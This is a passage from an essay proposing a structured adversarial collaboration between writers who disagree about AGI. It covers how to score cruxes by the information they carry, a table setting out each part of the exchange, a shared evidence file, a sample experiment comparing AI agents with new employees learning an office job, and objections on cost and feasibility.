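For the concerned writer, the expected shift is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126. If C happened, both would become more worried, but the gap between them would nearly double. Observers might conclude that the sceptic had ignored the evidence, even though the sceptic's estimate would have risen more than thirteenfold.

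The plain shift makes C look 34 times as important to the concerned writer as to the sceptic. This is misleading, because someone who starts at 0.3% has little room to move on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use a measure from information theory instead: the share of a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe that the answer would remove, on average. A question would score 100% if its answer revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. C scores about 12% for the concerned writer and 21% for the sceptic, so it is actually more informative to the sceptic. The exchange should report both measures. (C is an unusually good crux. In the 2023 project, the typical participant's best question scored about 5% in the concerned group and 10% in the sceptical one.)

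To find candidates, the editor could borrow the interview method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The interviewers asked each expert for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that estimate a lot. The expert chose the best event, and the interviewers worked out its details. When some of the resulting questions were compared with popular ones from forecasting websites, the interview questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative. Only eight forecasters judged them, so the true advantage could be much smaller. McCaslin and colleagues regretted not asking the experts how likely each event was, a probability that the formula above requires.

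The editor should also make sure that the writers are answering the same question. Suppose they are asked to estimate the risk from AI if a strict new law on it is passed. One writer might lower their estimate because the law would help, while another might raise it because governments would pass such a law only after something frightening had happened. Both answers are reasonable, but they can't be compared unless the writers say whether they are considering only the law's effects or also the events that led to it.

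### Contents, limits and shared evidence

Kahneman once persuaded two critics to replace an angry exchange with a joint article that began with their points of agreement and then gave both views on each disputed topic. With six writers, an exchange about AGI could follow a similar order:

| Part | Who writes it | Word limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions and points of agreement | Everyone, from the editor's draft | 1,500 |
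| 2. Answers to the five questions | Each writer | 1,200 each |
| 3. An opponent's case, with the opponent's approval | Each writer | 300 each |
| 4. A reply to that opponent's strongest argument | Each writer | 700 each |
| 5. Five cruxes, with forecasts | Both sides together | 500 per crux |
| 6. Changes of mind and remaining objections | Each writer | 300 each |
| 7. A list of what remains disputed, and when evidence is due | The editor | 1,000 |

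This comes to 20,000 words, about twice the length of Alexander's letter to Pinker. At two weeks a part, it would take 14 weeks. Mellers and colleagues recommend firm deadlines because delay causes discord. Deadlines would also help keep an exchange about AI from becoming outdated. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein spent six or seven years on a joint paper about when to trust expert intuition. They reached a useful answer, but an exchange about AI that took that long would describe systems nobody still used.

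All the writers should work from one file of evidence. Each entry should list who produced the evidence, who paid for it and whether outsiders can check it. METR's study of Anthropic would go in with a note that the company redacted most of the key findings. If the writers need a new experiment, a neutral laboratory should collect the data, as in the $20 million programme of adversarial collaborations on consciousness that Kahneman describes.

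The last two parts matter because the writers will probably still disagree. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed after their study with Mellers, so each wrote his own interpretation of the results. In the list of remaining disputes, the editor should state whether each is about facts, definitions or values, so that readers know which ones new evidence could settle.

### A model entry: can AI learn a new job from experience?

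This question tests the claim that present methods lack continual learning. The six-month comparison of an AI agent with a new employee could serve as the test, once the writers had agreed on details such as these:

- In January 2028, 20 employers each give the same office job to a new employee and an AI agent. The agent can keep notes, but nobody may retrain it.
- After six months, both attempt new tasks from that job. So do a second new employee and a fresh copy of the agent, neither of which has any experience of the job.
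- Graders score the work without knowing who did it. The benefit of experience is the difference between the experienced worker's score and the beginner's.
- The agents pass if experience helps them at least 80% as much as it helps people. The neutral laboratory reports the result by 31 December 2028.

The jobs must be ones that a fresh copy of the agent does badly, since an agent that starts with nearly full marks has no room to improve. The entry might then read as follows, with invented figures:

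| | Expects AGI soon | Thinks present methods lack something |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Good notes and a long memory can replace most of what people learn on the job | Much of that learning is habit and judgement, which notes can't hold |
| Best evidence | Models can pick up simple tasks from a few examples, and agents are finishing much longer tasks than a year ago | Models improve mainly when developers train new ones, and a model in use can repeat the same mistake indefinitely |
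| Concedes now | Longer tasks don't prove that an agent learns from experience | An agent with notes does better than one without them |
| Chance that the agents pass | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if they pass | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if they fail | 40% | 10% |
| Would concede after an unwelcome result | Continual learning is a real obstacle, and more scaling may not remove it | A model with fixed parameters can learn a job without a new design |

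These answers imply that the first writer now gives AGI by 2035 a 66% chance and the second gives it 13%, a gap of 53 points. The gap would fall to 40 points if the agents passed and to 30 if they failed. Unlike C, this question would bring the two writers' estimates closer whatever the answer, because each writer would be surprised by a different result.

Whichever writer lost could still dispute the result. The first could say that companies will retrain their models every month, and the second could say that office jobs are too easy. Both should have to state these objections in the entry, before the experiment starts. If the first writer thinks monthly retraining is enough, the experiment should include a group of agents retrained every month.

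### Objections

The exchange would be expensive. In the 2023 project, the organisers moderated about 35 hour-long calls, besides the participants' own work. McCaslin and colleagues say their method is labour-intensive and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. If six writers gave 60 hours each and the editor 200, the exchange would take 560 hours, or $84,000 at $150 an hour. That is a modest price if governments and donors use the result, though the job experiment would cost much more. Of the 29 scholars whom Isch and colleagues questioned, 27 said they would do another adversarial collaboration, nine of them only in the right circumstances. But everyone in that sample had finished or nearly finished a project, so it excludes people who gave up.

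Writers might also write to please their own supporters. Kahneman and Klein both had colleagues who objected to their working together, and effective altruists and AI researchers have much larger audiences online. The editor can reduce this temptation by keeping drafts private, publishing all the parts at once and holding no vote on who won. Publishing the original forecasts alongside the final ones would show readers whose forecasts had changed. A writer could still claim victory on X afterwards, but the opponent could point to the list of disputes that the writer had approved.

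Philip Tetlock, who later helped to run the 2023 project, and Gregory Mitchell have argued that adversarial collaboration is "most feasible when least needed" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Adversarial collaboration*), because it works best when opponents already respect each other and agree on what counts as evidence. But Clark, Isch and colleagues, in *Assume a can opener*, consider adversarial design especially important in politically charged debates with high stakes. Both points apply to an exchange about AGI. Its writers could probably agree on tests of job learning or research speed, but they may never agree on how much weight to give a theoretical argument about superintelligence. Even if they made progress only on the questions they could test, the exchange would show readers how much of the dispute depends on the weight given to such arguments.

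Many of the important questions, such as whether humanity will be extinct by 2100, will also resolve too late for forecasts to be scored in the usual way. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. Each side could predict what the other will believe in a year, which would also test how well the two sides understand each other. But this measures knowledge of people's opinions, so everyone could score well while sharing the same mistake.

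The exchange therefore still needs short-term tests, and even 2028 may be too late for some of them. Todd, for example, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, before the job experiment would begin. At least two of the five cruxes should be ones that can be settled by the end of 2027. One could be whether Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice their old rate or have sped up again.
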